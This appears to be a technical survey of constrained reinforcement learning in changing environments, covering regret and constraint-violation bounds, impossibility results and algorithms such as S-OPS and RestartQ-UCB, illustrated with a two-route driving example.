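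This theory gives its weakest guarantees for budgets strict enough to limit rare disasters. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost is the probability of a crash, and a budget of b = 0.3 permits crashes in 30% of episodes. Limiting crashes to at most one in 10,000 episodes requires b = 0.0001. The strict-feasibility margin γ can't be larger than b, since no policy costs less than zero. The guaranteed limit on the Lagrange multiplier, H/γ, is then at least 10,000H, and bounds that contain 1/γ grow by the same factor. Over K = 10,000 episodes, the budget permits a total cost of 1, but a violation bound of order √K, which is 100 before any constants, would allow a hundred times as many crashes.

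Guarantees are harder to obtain when the constraints themselves are random. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) considers constraints that are drawn at random before play and that the learner observes only with noise. It measures positive violation against the constraints as drawn. If the noise distribution is not fixed in advance, two environments with different safe actions can produce identical observations, and then regret or violation must grow in proportion to K. If the noise has a fixed Gaussian distribution that the learner knows, sublinear rates remain possible in principle, but no algorithm can keep both regret and violation at order K^{1−δ} for any fixed δ > 0. The rates of order √K for positive violation therefore depend on measuring it against average costs.

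### Why no agent can match the policy that is feasible on average

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that an agent cannot, in general, earn as much as the best fixed policy that is feasible on average while keeping its own average cost within the budget. They studied a repeated game without states, in which an opponent called Nature influences the rewards and costs. A decision problem without states is a CMDP with one state and one step, so the result also holds for CMDPs. The two routes are enough to show the argument, which has four premises:

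- The agent competes with the best fixed policy whose average cost over the whole run is within the budget.
- Costs can change during the run, and the agent does not know in advance how.
- The agent's choices depend only on what it has observed so far and on its own randomness.
- Both static regret and cumulative violation should grow more slowly than K.

In the first half of the run, the slow route has reward 0.2 and cost 0, as usual, and the fast route has reward 1 and cost 0.6. In the second half, both routes have reward 0.2 and the same cost, which is either 0 (the low-cost ending) or 0.3 (the high-cost ending).

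The benchmark depends on the ending. With the low-cost ending, "always fast" has an average cost of 0.3, so it is feasible on average and the agent has to match it. With the high-cost ending, the second half uses up its own share of the budget, so the fixed policy can go fast at most half the time.

Now let m be the average probability with which the agent goes fast in the first half. By the third premise, m is the same for both endings, because everything the agent observes before the midpoint is the same. If the cheap ending follows, the agent has lost 0.8 for each fast trip that it didn't take, and the second half offers no extra reward with which to catch up:

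regret (cheap ending) = 0.8 · (1 − m) · K/2 = 0.4K(1 − m).

If the dear ending follows, the agent has spent 0.6m per episode in the first half against a budget of 0.3. The second half costs 0.3 whatever the agent does, so it leaves no savings to offset the excess:

violation (dear ending) ≥ (0.6m − 0.3) · K/2 = 0.3K(m − 1/2).

Regret is small in the low-cost ending only if m is close to 1, and violation is small in the high-cost ending only if m is close to 1/2 or below, so no single m keeps both small. If the agent keeps its regret in the low-cost ending to at most 100 over 10,000 episodes, m must be at least 0.975, and its violation in the high-cost ending is then at least 1,425. The best compromise is m = 0.786, which makes both quantities about 0.086K, or 857 over 10,000 episodes. For any m, at least one of the two therefore grows in proportion to K, and the fourth premise fails.

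As in the knapsack example, better learning would not help, because the right amount of fast driving depends on future costs. *Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* (2022) proves that the impossibility remains even if the agent knows the next round's reward and constraint functions before it acts. In the example, the agent would learn what happens in the second half only as the first half ends.

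The violation can grow linearly in K even when the strict-feasibility margin is positive. In the dear ending the margin is zero, because every policy costs exactly the budget. If both routes cost 0.2 there instead, the margin is 0.1, and an agent that always went fast in the first half still ends with a violation of 0.1K. If both cost x, with 0 < x ≤ 0.3, the violation is xK/2.

*No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) also compares two runs that agree up to the midpoint. It shows that, with costs scaled so that the budget is 0 and no cost exceeds 1, an agent with sublinear violation cannot guarantee more than a fraction γ/(1 + γ) of the optimal reward when the margin is γ. In the second instance, the risky action still has a high cost after the midpoint and the safe action loses almost all its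 margin, so the agent can hardly make up for earlier overspending.

In Mannor and colleagues' own proof, Nature switches repeatedly because they judge the agent by its long-run average reward, in which the effect of a single switch would fade. With costs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the budget in their game is 1/2. The risky action always gives a reward of 1, and Nature chooses whether its cost is 0 or 1. The safe action always has a cost of 0, and its reward is 0 when the risky action's cost is 0 and −1 when that cost is 1.

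Nature first makes the risky action expensive, and continues until the agent has taken it in at most three quarters of all rounds so far. This must eventually happen, because the budget allows the risky action in only half the rounds if it is always expensive. Nature then makes the risky action free for as many rounds as it was expensive. "Always risky" now has an average cost of 1/2, so it is feasible on average, and it has earned 1 per round. The agent has taken the risky action in at most 7/8 of the rounds, so it has earned at most 7/8 per round. Nature then repeats the cycle, and at the end of each cycle the agent's average reward is at least 1/8 below that of "always risky".

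### A small variation budget does not help, but another benchmark does

The two-ending example contains one switch, so its variation budget B is 1.4 with the low-cost ending and 1.1 with the high-cost one, however long the run is. This means no bound made up of B and a power of K with exponent below 1 can hold for both static regret against this benchmark and violation. Corruption C is 0.4K in both endings, so bounds of order √K + C are consistent with the impossibility result, as Stradi and colleagues note for their own bounds.

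Changing the first premise removes the obstacle. Against the best policy of each episode, the agent only needs to go fast half the time in the first half, which incurs a cost of exactly 0.3. In the second half, both routes earn the same reward and stay within the budget. The agent therefore has zero dynamic regret and zero violation whichever ending follows, without knowing it in advance. In the low-cost ending, it earns 0.2K less than "always fast" would have, but its regret is zero because the benchmark is weaker in this environment. Bounds on dynamic regret still grow with B.

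An agent can also keep both violation and regret against a fixed benchmark sublinear, if the benchmark must be feasible in every episode. Sun and colleagues prove bounds of order √K on regret and K^{3/4} on cumulative violation, even when the losses and constraints change arbitrarily. They assume that at least one fixed decision satisfies every constraint, and that after each round the agent sees the loss and constraint values of every decision, including those it did not take. In the two-ending example, their benchmark goes fast half the time, as the best policy of each episode may also do.

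*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) requires the benchmark to meet its budget over shorter stretches of the run. Stretches of one episode give the strict benchmark, and a single stretch of K episodes gives the loose one. In the two-ending example, stretches of up to K/2 episodes fit inside the first half, so the benchmark could again go fast only half the time there, which removes the conflict.

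A guarantee can also keep the best policy as the benchmark but require only a fraction of its reward. In the two-route example, this requires no learning. If the slow route costs 0 and no cost exceeds 1, a driver who takes the fast route with probability 0.3 in every episode never exceeds the budget of 0.3 and earns at least 30% of what any fixed policy earns. In general, the agent mixes a strictly safe policy with the optimal one, so that the amount by which the safe policy stays under budget offsets the highest cost the optimal policy could incur.

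Stradi, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in CMDPs*, gave the first CMDP algorithm with guarantees when an adversary chooses the constraints. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) gives a later algorithm with violation of order √K over K episodes. It guarantees a fraction of the optimal reward of order γ/(γ + H), where γ is the margin and H is the number of steps per episode. For γ = 0.3 and H = 10 this is about 3%, so the reward guarantee is very weak for long episodes.

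Mannor and colleagues determined the highest reward that an agent can guarantee when there is a single constraint. Let q be the fraction of rounds in which Nature makes the risky action expensive, and plot the reward of the best fixed policy that is feasible on average against q. The highest guaranteed reward is the largest convex function that never rises above this curve. In their game, this function is 1 − q. At q = 1/2 the agent can therefore guarantee 1/2, while the best fixed policy earns 1. Using the best policy for each round also earns 1/2 on average at this q, because it earns 1 when the risky action is free and 0 when it is expensive.

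The impossibility also depends on the second premise, that costs can change. Mannor and colleagues show that if the agent's actions alone determine the cost, the curve is already convex, and the agent can match the best fixed policy even though Nature still controls the rewards.

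## When only the rewards change

The mildest change of task alters only the agent's goal. Rewards differ from episode to episode, while expected costs and transition probabilities stay fixed. In the two-route example, the fast route could give a reward of 1 on days with urgent deliveries and 0 on other days, while its cost stays at 0.9.

When only the rewards change, a policy's expected cost is the same in every episode. A fixed policy that is feasible on average is therefore feasible in every episode, so the two versions of the static benchmark are the same. This removes the conflict between regret and violation that Mannor and colleagues proved for changing costs. Algorithms can keep both regret and violation at order √K even if an adversary picks the rewards.

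### Cost data that stay valid

Cost observations made under an old goal are as useful as new ones. Suppose the driver uses the same optimistic cost estimate as before, 0.9 − w, where the half-width w is about 7.2/√n after n fast trips. The driver goes fast with a probability p that satisfies p(0.9 − w) ≤ 0.3. The true expected cost then exceeds the budget by at most pw, so each fast trip adds at most w to the positive violation on average. Over 10,000 episodes, the total positive violation is at most about 850, however often the goal changes, because w depends only on the number of fast trips.

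A change in rewards can still cause a burst of violation if it sends the agent somewhere unfamiliar. If the fast route earns no reward in the first half of the run, the driver avoids it and learns nothing about its cost. Once the route becomes worthwhile, the driver exceeds the budget by about 610 in the second half, compared with about 240 if it had already collected cost data in the first half. But since the costs stay fixed, the agent has to learn each one only once in the whole run.

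### A price that follows the goal

Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, study the case where rewards change arbitrarily and each episode's costs come from a fixed distribution. Earlier algorithms for this problem needed to know the transition probabilities. With their algorithm, the agent learns these probabilities from the paths it takes, but it sees the complete reward and cost tables at the end of each episode, including entries for actions it didn't take.

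The algorithm keeps a tally Q of overspending, which starts at zero. Before each episode, the agent chooses an occupancy measure that does well on the last episode's rewards minus Q/(H√K) times the last episode's costs, so Q/(H√K) acts as the Lagrange multiplier μ. A penalty for moving away from the previous plan keeps the agent from overreacting to a single episode. The plan may use any transition probabilities in a confidence set around the observed frequencies. The agent then updates the tally by

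Q ← max{Q + (expected cost of the plan) − b, 0}.

Q rises by at least as much as each plan exceeds the budget, so the plans' total excess is at most the final value of Q plus a correction for how much the plans change between episodes. When Q is high, the agent favors policies that use less of the budget, and Q falls again, which keeps it at order √K. To limit the correction, the agent updates its confidence set only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. The remaining violation comes from the gap between the planned occupancy measure and the real one, which shrinks as the agent learns the transitions.

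With high probability, regret and cumulative violation are both at most of order H|S|√(|A|K), up to logarithmic factors. Here |A| is the number of actions, and |S| counts a state separately for each step at which the agent can be in it. If there are S states at every step, |S| is about HS and the bound is about H²S√(|A|K). The regret bound is about √(H|S|) times the known lower bound.

The theorem bounds static regret, which compares the agent with the best fixed policy, so it doesn't require the agent to adapt when the rewards change. Suppose the fast route has a cost of 0.2 and its reward drops from 1 to 0 at the midpoint, while the slow route's reward stays at 0.2. The best fixed policy always takes the fast route and earns an average of 0.5 per episode. An agent that does the same has zero regret, although it earns nothing in the last 5,000 episodes and ends up with 1,000 less reward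 than if it had switched to the slow route at the midpoint.

The optimal multiplier also changes with the rewards, even though the costs do not. At a cost of 0.9, it is 0.889 when the fast route's reward is 1 and zero when that reward is lower than the slow route's. Qiu and colleagues therefore assume that the optimal multipliers stay bounded when rewards are averaged over any √K consecutive episodes, which is a weaker requirement than Slater's condition.

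Having to relearn the penalty can lead to repeated violations. Consider a simplified driver who uses the same tally but reacts to the penalty at once. With H = 1 and K = 10,000, the driver takes the fast route until Q reaches 89, after 148 episodes. If the fast route then becomes worthless for 296 episodes, the driver takes the slow route and Q falls back to zero. When the fast route is rewarding again, the driver exceeds the budget by another 89. If this cycle repeats throughout the run, the positive violation reaches about 2,000, while the cumulative violation never exceeds 89. The real algorithm changes its policy more gradually, but its theorem doesn't rule out this pattern.

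### Constraints that hold without cancellation

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* by using cost estimates to decide which policies the agent may use. They also drop the assumption that the agent sees complete tables, so it observes rewards and costs only for the states and actions it visits. Their three settings differ in what the agent knows about safe policies.

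The first setting assumes only that some feasible policy exists. The SV-OPS algorithm estimates the loss of each visited state and action (1 minus its reward) and divides it by an upper bound on the probability of the visit, so that rare visits count for more. It shifts the occupancy measure away from high losses and then projects it onto the set of measures whose optimistic cost is within budget. As in Efroni and colleagues' method, this set contains the best policy because the cost estimates are optimistic, and it shrinks towards the truly feasible policies as cost data accumulate. With high probability, regret and positive violation are both of order H|S|√(|A|K). Qiu and colleagues' method has the same rate, but its violation measure lets episodes under budget cancel those over it. The drawback of SV-OPS is the computation needed to solve a convex program in every episode.

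The second setting requires the agent to stay within budget in every episode, including the first. This is impossible if the agent knows no safe policy, so Stradi and colleagues assume that it knows one that is strictly within budget, along with that policy's expected cost. They argue that many applications have such a "do-nothing" policy. Because the costs are fixed, that policy stays safe as the rewards change.

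Their algorithm S-OPS tosses a biased coin before each episode to choose between the known policy and the one SV-OPS would pick. Let γ₀ be the amount by which the known policy stays under the budget, and let u be a pessimistic estimate of the other policy's cost. If u is above b, the agent uses the known policy with probability

λ = (u − b)/(u − b + γ₀),

which makes the expected cost at most b even if the true cost is as high as u. Otherwise it doesn't need the known policy.

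In the two-route example, the known policy is "always slow", with γ₀ = 0.3. At first u = 1, so the driver goes fast 30% of the time. Suppose the fast route has a true cost of 0.2 and always gives a reward of 1, so that always going fast would be both safe and best. With the confidence interval above, the driver needs about 5,160 fast trips before the pessimistic cost falls to 0.3, which takes about 6,670 episodes. The budget holds in every episode, but the driver's caution leads to roughly 1,500 slow trips, which lose about 1,200 in reward.

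In the third setting, a strictly safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know it. The algorithm CV-OPS first searches for such a policy using two learners. One chooses policies that reduce violation, and the other puts weight on whichever constraint is most violated. The search ends when the observed slack clearly exceeds the estimation error, and the agent then runs S-OPS using the result. Positive violation is at most of order 1/γ⁴, regardless of how long the algorithm runs.

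A constant bound can still be very large. For γ = 0.3, H = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the length of the search is more than 100 million episodes. Even with the improvement that the paper describes, which replaces the fourth powers with squares, it would be more than 10,000. A real search may end much sooner, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a run of 10,000 episodes.

Regret must depend on the margin γ if an algorithm's violation grows more slowly than √K. Stradi and colleagues prove that any such algorithm has regret of order √K/γ in some environment, even with a single state and one constraint.

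### A better starting policy

The regret bound for S-OPS originally grew as √K/γ₀² for γ₀ below 1, which is much larger than √K/γ if the known policy is barely safe. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) closes this gap in two steps.

They first prove that S-OPS itself has regret of order √K/γ₀. The agent rarely uses the other policy when its estimated cost is very high, but the original analysis still counted the uncertainty about that policy in full. Weighting the uncertainty by the probability of using the policy removes one factor of 1/γ₀.

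The MA-OPS algorithm adds to S-OPS a search for a safer starting policy. The agent uses optimistic costs to find the policy that appears to have the largest margin, and pessimistic costs to calculate how much margin that policy is sure to have. It explores, using the same coin toss as S-OPS to stay within budget, until the pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic one. It then runs S-OPS from the new policy. Regret is of order √K/γ + 1/(γ₀γ), and every episode is within budget with high probability. The length of the search doesn't grow with K.

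Suppose the driver initially knows only a third route with cost 0.29, and does not yet know that the slow route has zero cost. Then γ₀ = 0.01 and γ = 0.3. For K = 10,000, ignoring all other factors, the original bound is 1,000,000 and the improved bound for S-OPS is 10,000. The improved bound is still no better than the trivial limit for a one-step problem. The bound for MA-OPS is about 670.

Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that is safe in every episode can achieve a better dependence on K and the two margins. The term 1/(γ₀γ) comes from two environments in which different actions are safe. Until the agent can tell them apart, it may use only policies that are safe in both, and it learns little from these policies about which environment it is in.

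| Algorithm | What it requires | Violation | Static regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues' | Full tables after each episode, bounded multipliers | √K, cumulative | √K |
| SV-OPS | A feasible policy exists | √K, positive | √K |
| S-OPS | A known strictly safe policy | None | √K/γ₀ |
| MA-OPS | A known strictly safe policy | None | √K/γ + 1/(γ₀γ) |
| CV-OPS | A strictly safe policy exists | 1/γ⁴, positive | √K/γ² + 1/γ⁴ |

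The table leaves out logarithms and factors for the size of the environment, and assumes margins of at most 1.

### Shrinking margins when nothing changes

If the rewards are fixed too, an agent can control positive violation without solving a convex program in every episode. Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming method already had positive violation of order √K, but methods that update the policy directly were still at K^0.93 in 2024. Stradi and colleagues reached √K with the policy-optimisation method that switches the multiplier between 0 and (H + 1)/γ. The high value makes exceeding the budget worse than staying within it. In the two-route example it is 6.67, so "always fast", whose cost of 0.9 is 0.6 over the budget, is worth 1 − 6.67 · 0.6 = −3. Because the multiplier jumps between episodes, the penalised reward r − μg changes even though the environment doesn't, so the method updates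 its policy with an algorithm built for adversarial rewards. Its violation bound doesn't depend on γ.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives an algorithm, FlexDOME, whose positive violation grows only logarithmically with K. In episode k, FlexDOME learns with a tightened budget b − ε_k, where the safety margin ε_k shrinks as k^(−1/6). It also adds penalty terms that damp the oscillation of the policy and multiplier. Three kinds of error can push an episode over budget: the remaining distance from the target policy and multiplier, errors in the estimates, and the bias from the penalties. The proof shows that all three shrink at least as fast as ε_k, up to logarithms, so the margin eventually covers them in every episode and not only in total, which would let safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones.

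The safety margin lowers the agent's reward, and regret is of order K^(5/6). Ignoring constants, that is about 2,150 at K = 10,000, compared with 100 for √K. This regret includes only the episodes in which the agent earns less than the best feasible policy.

The margin in the theorem is also too large to use. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random environments with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. If the unspecified constant in their formula were 1, the margin after 10,000 episodes would still be about 18 (at δ = 0.05), although a policy's total cost per episode can't exceed 5. They therefore multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ in the experiments. Violation then stayed near zero over five random seeds while two competing methods oscillated, but the theorem doesn't cover a margin that small.

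If the costs changed, FlexDOME would fail in three ways. First, it estimates costs by averaging over the whole history. If the cost of a fast trip rises from 0.2 to 0.9 after 5,000 fast trips, the average takes another 833 fast trips to reach the budget of 0.3, and those trips exceed the budget by 500 in total. Second, its safety margin shrinks on a fixed schedule, so it is small when a late change happens and does not grow in response. Third, recovery is slow, because in episode k the bound on the agent's distance from its target shrinks only by a factor of about 1 − 1/k. If a change at episode 5,000 pushes the agent away from its target, the bound takes until episode 10,000 to halve.

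The last problem would also arise if only the rewards changed, since new rewards move the target policy and multiplier. FlexDOME's guarantee of near-constant violation therefore doesn't carry over to this setting. SV-OPS and S-OPS don't have this problem because they limit the agent's choice of policies using only cost and transition data, which stay valid when the rewards change.

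## Discarding old data: windows, restarts and discounting

When costs or transition probabilities change, old observations mislead the agent. In the roadworks example, where the fast route's cost rises from 0.2 to 0.9, an average over 5,000 old trips needed 833 new ones to reach the budget of 0.3. Algorithms for changing environments avoid this by forgetting, usually in one of three ways:

- A sliding window keeps only the data from the most recent W episodes.
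- Periodic restarts discard everything after every W episodes, and learning begins again from nothing.
- Exponentially decaying weights multiply the weight of each observation by a factor η, slightly below 1, after every episode. The weights add up to about 1/(1 − η), which plays the role of W.

Suppose W is 464 and the driver goes fast on every trip. The average reaches 0.3 about 66 trips after the change with a sliding window, and about 71 trips after it with decaying weights. With restarts, the delay is at most 66 trips and averages 33. It is shorter when the change comes soon after a restart, because there is less old data to outweigh. But the agent has no data just after a restart and must explore again, even if nothing has changed.

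### How long to remember

A short memory holds few observations, and a long one holds stale ones. Consider a sliding window and an action that the agent takes in most episodes. The estimate rests on about W observations, so its error is about 1/√W, which adds up to K/√W over the run. The data are also up to W episodes old, so the average can differ from the current value by as much as the environment changed within the window. Each change between consecutive episodes stays in the window for W episodes, so this error adds up to at most WB. Together,

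total error ≈ K/√W + W·B.

Over K episodes with total change B, a window of W episodes gives a learning error of about K/√W and an error from outdated data of up to about WB. Both can appear as lost reward or broken budgets. They are equal at W = (K/B)^{2/3}, where each is K^{2/3}B^{1/3}. Restarting every W episodes gives the same formula, because each of the K/W blocks has an error of about √W from learning plus up to W times the change within the block. In episodes of H steps, the effect of changes in transition probabilities can be multiplied by up to H, as it is for the cost of an unchanged policy.

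For K = 100,000 and B = 10, the best window is about 464 episodes. Each part of the error is then about 4,640, and so is the total, since bounds of this kind ignore factors such as 2. In a fixed environment the corresponding figure is √K = 316, about 15 times smaller.

If B stays the same while the run gets longer, the average error per episode shrinks as K^{−1/3}, so halving it takes eight times as many episodes. But B often grows with the run. If costs keep drifting at the same speed, B and the bound are both proportional to K. At the speed in this example, the average error stays at 0.046 per episode however long the agent learns. If B is below 1/√K, the best window is longer than the run, so the agent should keep all its data.

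With constants included, forgetting adds much more violation than the figures above indicate. Suppose the fast route has a cost of 0.9 throughout, and the driver uses the same optimistic cost estimate as before, with a half-width of about 7.8/√n for K = 100,000. After a restart, the driver takes the fast route 169 times in a row before the optimistic cost rises above the budget. The driver exceeds the budget by about 203 in total over a block of 464 episodes, and by about 43,700 over the run. A driver who never restarts exceeds it by about 2,880 over the run. Both run totals are about nine times what the simple formulas give.

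### Why no algorithm has a better rate

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, prove a matching lower bound for linear bandits. A linear bandit has no states, and each action is a vector x whose expected reward is its inner product with an unknown d-dimensional vector θ. θ may change from round to round, and B is the total distance it moves.

The proof cuts the K rounds into blocks of N rounds and gives each block a new θ, with every entry equal to √(d/4N) or −√(d/4N). These entries are so small that N noisy observations are barely enough to find their signs. By a known result for fixed environments, any algorithm has regret at least of order d√N for some such θ. Each block's θ is chosen to be bad for the learner, and earlier blocks give no information about it, so the total regret over the K/N blocks is at least of order dK/√N.

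Shorter blocks make this loss larger, but they also increase the total variation. θ moves by at most d/√N from one block to the next, so the total variation is at most dK/N^{3/2}. This bound is within B when N is at least (dK/B)^{2/3}, and at the smallest such N the loss is of order d^{2/3}B^{1/3}K^{2/3}.

With d = 1, K = 100,000 and B = 10, the blocks have 464 rounds, the same as the best window. There are about 215 blocks, and θ is either 0.023 or −0.023 in each. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the average over a whole block has a standard error of about 0.046, twice the magnitude of θ, so the agent has only a rough idea of the sign when the block ends.

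The lower bound on dynamic regret also applies to CMDPs, since a bandit is a CMDP whose budget never binds. It gives no lower bound on violation, because the construction has no costs.

### Restarts and windows without episodes

Much of the early work on changing Markov decision processes concerns a single run of T steps in which the agent is never reset to a starting state. Its bounds depend on the diameter D, the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest policy. Jaksch and colleagues (2010) introduced UCRL, which plans optimistically within confidence intervals, and included a version that restarts on a schedule set by the number of changes L. The regret bound for this version grows as L^{1/3}T^{2/3}, which exceeds T under a steady drift because something changes at every step. Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018), in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for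 Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards*, replaced the restarts with a sliding window and derived its best size.

*Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer) instead bases the restart schedule on the variation B. Phase i lasts i²/B² steps, so phases get longer and the schedule doesn't depend on T. With B = 10, the agent is in roughly its 310th phase after 100,000 steps. That phase lasts about 965 steps, twice the best window from the simple formula. Regret is of order DS√A · B^{1/3}T^{2/3} for S states and A actions.

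For their proof, Ortner and colleagues widen each confidence interval by the amount of change within the phase, so that the intervals contain every environment the agent has met since the last restart. The agent therefore has to know how much the environment changes in each phase, a much stronger requirement than knowing the total change.

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, need only the total. They use a sliding window with widened confidence intervals, and show that a window with ordinary intervals can fail badly. Their counterexample has two states with two actions each. At any time, one action in each state leads to the other state and the other action stays put, so moving between states takes one step. Occasionally the actions swap roles.

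Suppose the gates swap every 116 steps, three times in a window of 464 steps, and the driver's choices happen to follow the swaps, so that the driver almost always picks the gate that leads back and crosses only twice. In the window's data, no gate leads across more than once in 117 uses. Crossing therefore seems to take at least 117 steps, although it takes one step in each actual environment. The window's data average several environments, and the average can have a far larger diameter than any of them.

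This matters because UCRL's regret is proportional to the diameter of the environment it plans for. If the other depot seems almost unreachable, going there seems hardly worthwhile, even when the rewards there are high. Ordinary confidence intervals help only a little. They allow a crossing probability of order √(log W/W) at most, so the diameter still grows as √(W/log W).

The remedy is to widen every interval for transition probabilities by a constant η (not the decay factor above). Optimistic planning can then give each gate a probability of at least η/2 of leading across, which limits the apparent crossing time to about 2/η steps. The extra optimism adds regret of up to about η times the diameter per step. The widening can also fail if the true transition probabilities lie outside even the widened intervals, but this requires the environment to change by more than η within the window,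 which a total variation of B allows only about B/η times.

The best choice of η and W gives regret of order D·B^{1/4}S^{2/3}√A·T^{3/4}. For T = 100,000 and B = 10, ignoring the factors in D, S and A, the window is 100 steps, the widening is 0.1 and the regret bound is about 10,000. Ortner and colleagues' bound is 4,640 on the same terms, so knowing the change in each phase roughly halves the bound in this example.

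Episodic problems avoid this difficulty because every episode ends after H steps, so the remaining reward is at most H whatever the estimated transition probabilities are.

### An error in the linear case

Cheung and colleagues also gave a sliding-window algorithm for linear bandits and claimed that its regret matched their lower bound. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* points out a mistake in their proof that three later papers on decaying weights and restarts had repeated.

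The mistake is in how the old proof bounds the error from stale data. When the agent estimates each action separately, each estimate is a plain average, so it lies between the smallest and largest values in the window and is wrong by at most the change within the window. In a linear bandit, the agent instead fits one vector to the rewards of many overlapping actions. This vector can fall outside the range of values that θ took, and the old proof did not validly show that its error stays as small as that of an average.

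The corrected proof multiplies the error from stale data by √(dW). The total becomes dK/√W + √d·B·W^{3/2}, and the best window gives regret of order d^{7/8}B^{1/4}K^{3/4}. With d = 1 in the formula, K = 100,000 and B = 10, the window shrinks from 464 to 100 and the regret grows from about 4,640 to about 10,000. The exponents are the same as in the depot problem, but the cause is different.

Cheung and colleagues later revised their paper to assume that all actions are orthogonal, which makes the fit a set of separate averages again. The simple trade-off therefore still holds for finite environments, where every state and action has its own estimate. For linear environments, Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo reached the rate K^{2/3} in 2021 by testing for changes instead of discarding old data on a fixed schedule.

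*Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* also extends decaying weights from bandits to episodes of H steps. Its algorithm estimates the value of each action by weighted least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Its regret is of order d^{5/4}H²B^{1/4}K^{3/4}, the same rate that restarts achieve. For d = 1, K = 100,000 and B = 10, the best decay factor is about 0.99, so an observation loses about 63% of its weight in 100 episodes. Experiments with bandits have confirmed that restarts suit abrupt changes, while decaying weights suit gradual ones. The computation for decaying weights also grows with the square of K, because the algorithm recalculates its estimates for all past observations in every episode.

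### Restarting less often and forgetting less

*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) applies restarts to Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each state, action and step and doesn't estimate transition probabilities. At the start of each block, the paper's RestartQ-UCB algorithm resets every estimate to the highest possible value, which is H at the first step and 1 at the last. These high estimates make the agent explore, because it keeps trying an overestimated action until observations bring that action's estimate down.

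The regret is of order (SAB)^{1/3}H^{5/3}K^{2/3}, a factor of H^{1/3} above the lower bound for this setting. For a problem the size of the two-route example, with K = 100,000 and B = 10, the algorithm's formula gives about 171 blocks of 585 episodes.

These blocks are the weak point in practice because the agent discards everything it has learnt 170 times, whether or not anything has changed. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* proposes three modifications.

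A partial restart raises each learnt value only enough to keep it above the true optimum, instead of resetting it to the maximum. If the agent knows the variation budget, it can calculate how much the optimal value of any action may have risen since the last restart, and it adds that amount to the learnt value. This works provided that the learnt value had not fallen too low before the restart.

An algorithm with adaptive restarts records how many episodes its first round of learning took, how much reward it earned in that round, and the most it has earned since in any stretch of the same length. It restarts if it forecasts more reward from another round of learning followed by its best past performance than from continuing at its current rate. Suppose the first round lasted 500 episodes and earned 300, the best later stretch earned 450 and the latest one earned 350. With n stretches of 500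 episodes left, restarting is better when 350n < 300 + 450(n − 1), that is, when more than 750 episodes remain.

Selective restarts change only the values along the path that led to the current state, by an amount based on the same calculation as in partial restarts.

In tests, these methods had up to 74% less dynamic regret than RestartQ-UCB in randomly generated environments and up to 91% less in "combination lock" environments, where only a long sequence of correct actions leads to the main reward. No theorem shows that adaptive or selective restarts keep the original guarantee.

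The adaptive rule would also be unsafe for an agent with a budget. Roadworks raise the fast route's cost but not its reward, so an agent that always goes fast sees no drop in reward. The rule never triggers a restart, and the agent keeps exceeding the budget. A version for CMDPs would need to track cost as well.

### Forgetting under a budget

CMDP algorithms, including Ding and Lavaei's and those of Wei and colleagues, mostly use restarts. There seems to be no published theorem for a CMDP algorithm with a sliding window, but the literature is scattered and one may exist. The closest result is Liu and colleagues' algorithm for bandits with knapsacks, which relies on recent data, but that problem has no states.

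A likely reason is that most of these algorithms keep more than data from earlier episodes. A primal-dual method adjusts its policy and its multiplier μ a little in each episode, so both still reflect old costs after the data have left the window. If the driver spent months on a cheap fast route, μ is close to zero when the roadworks start, however short the window is. A restart resets the estimates, the policy and the multiplier together. It also simplifies the proof, because each block can be analysed as a new learning problem in a fixed environment, with an extra term for the change inside the block.

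Stradi and colleagues' algorithms for corrupted CMDPs don't use a window either. One of their regret bounds multiplies the corruption C by m²H|S||A| and logarithmic factors, where m is the number of constraints. Even with one state and one constraint, having two actions doubles the C term in this bound.

Some recent work uses "sliding window" in another sense. In *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026), the window is part of the constraint, which every w consecutive rounds must satisfy exactly, and the agent doesn't discard data. Moving from one safe action to a better one may be impossible without breaking the constraint on the way, in which case regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

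### When transitions change arbitrarily

If transition probabilities can change in any way from one episode to the next, discarding old data does not help, because even data from the previous episode may be useless. The natural aim is then to match the best fixed policy. Algorithms can do this when only rewards change arbitrarily, but it is much harder when transitions do. Tian and colleagues proved in 2021 that regret must be at least of order min{K, √(2^H K)} if the agent sees only the path it took. For K = 100,000, the bound reaches K at H = 17, so no algorithm can guarantee much for episodes of that length.

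A driver who must turn left or right at each of 17 junctions illustrates why. One fixed sequence of turns leads to the destination. Somebody reshuffles the signs every night, so nothing the driver sees on the way shows whether the last turn was correct. The driver finds out only at the end of the trip whether the whole sequence was right, and there are 2^17 = 131,072 sequences to try. If the signs stayed the same, the driver could learn the route one junction at a time.

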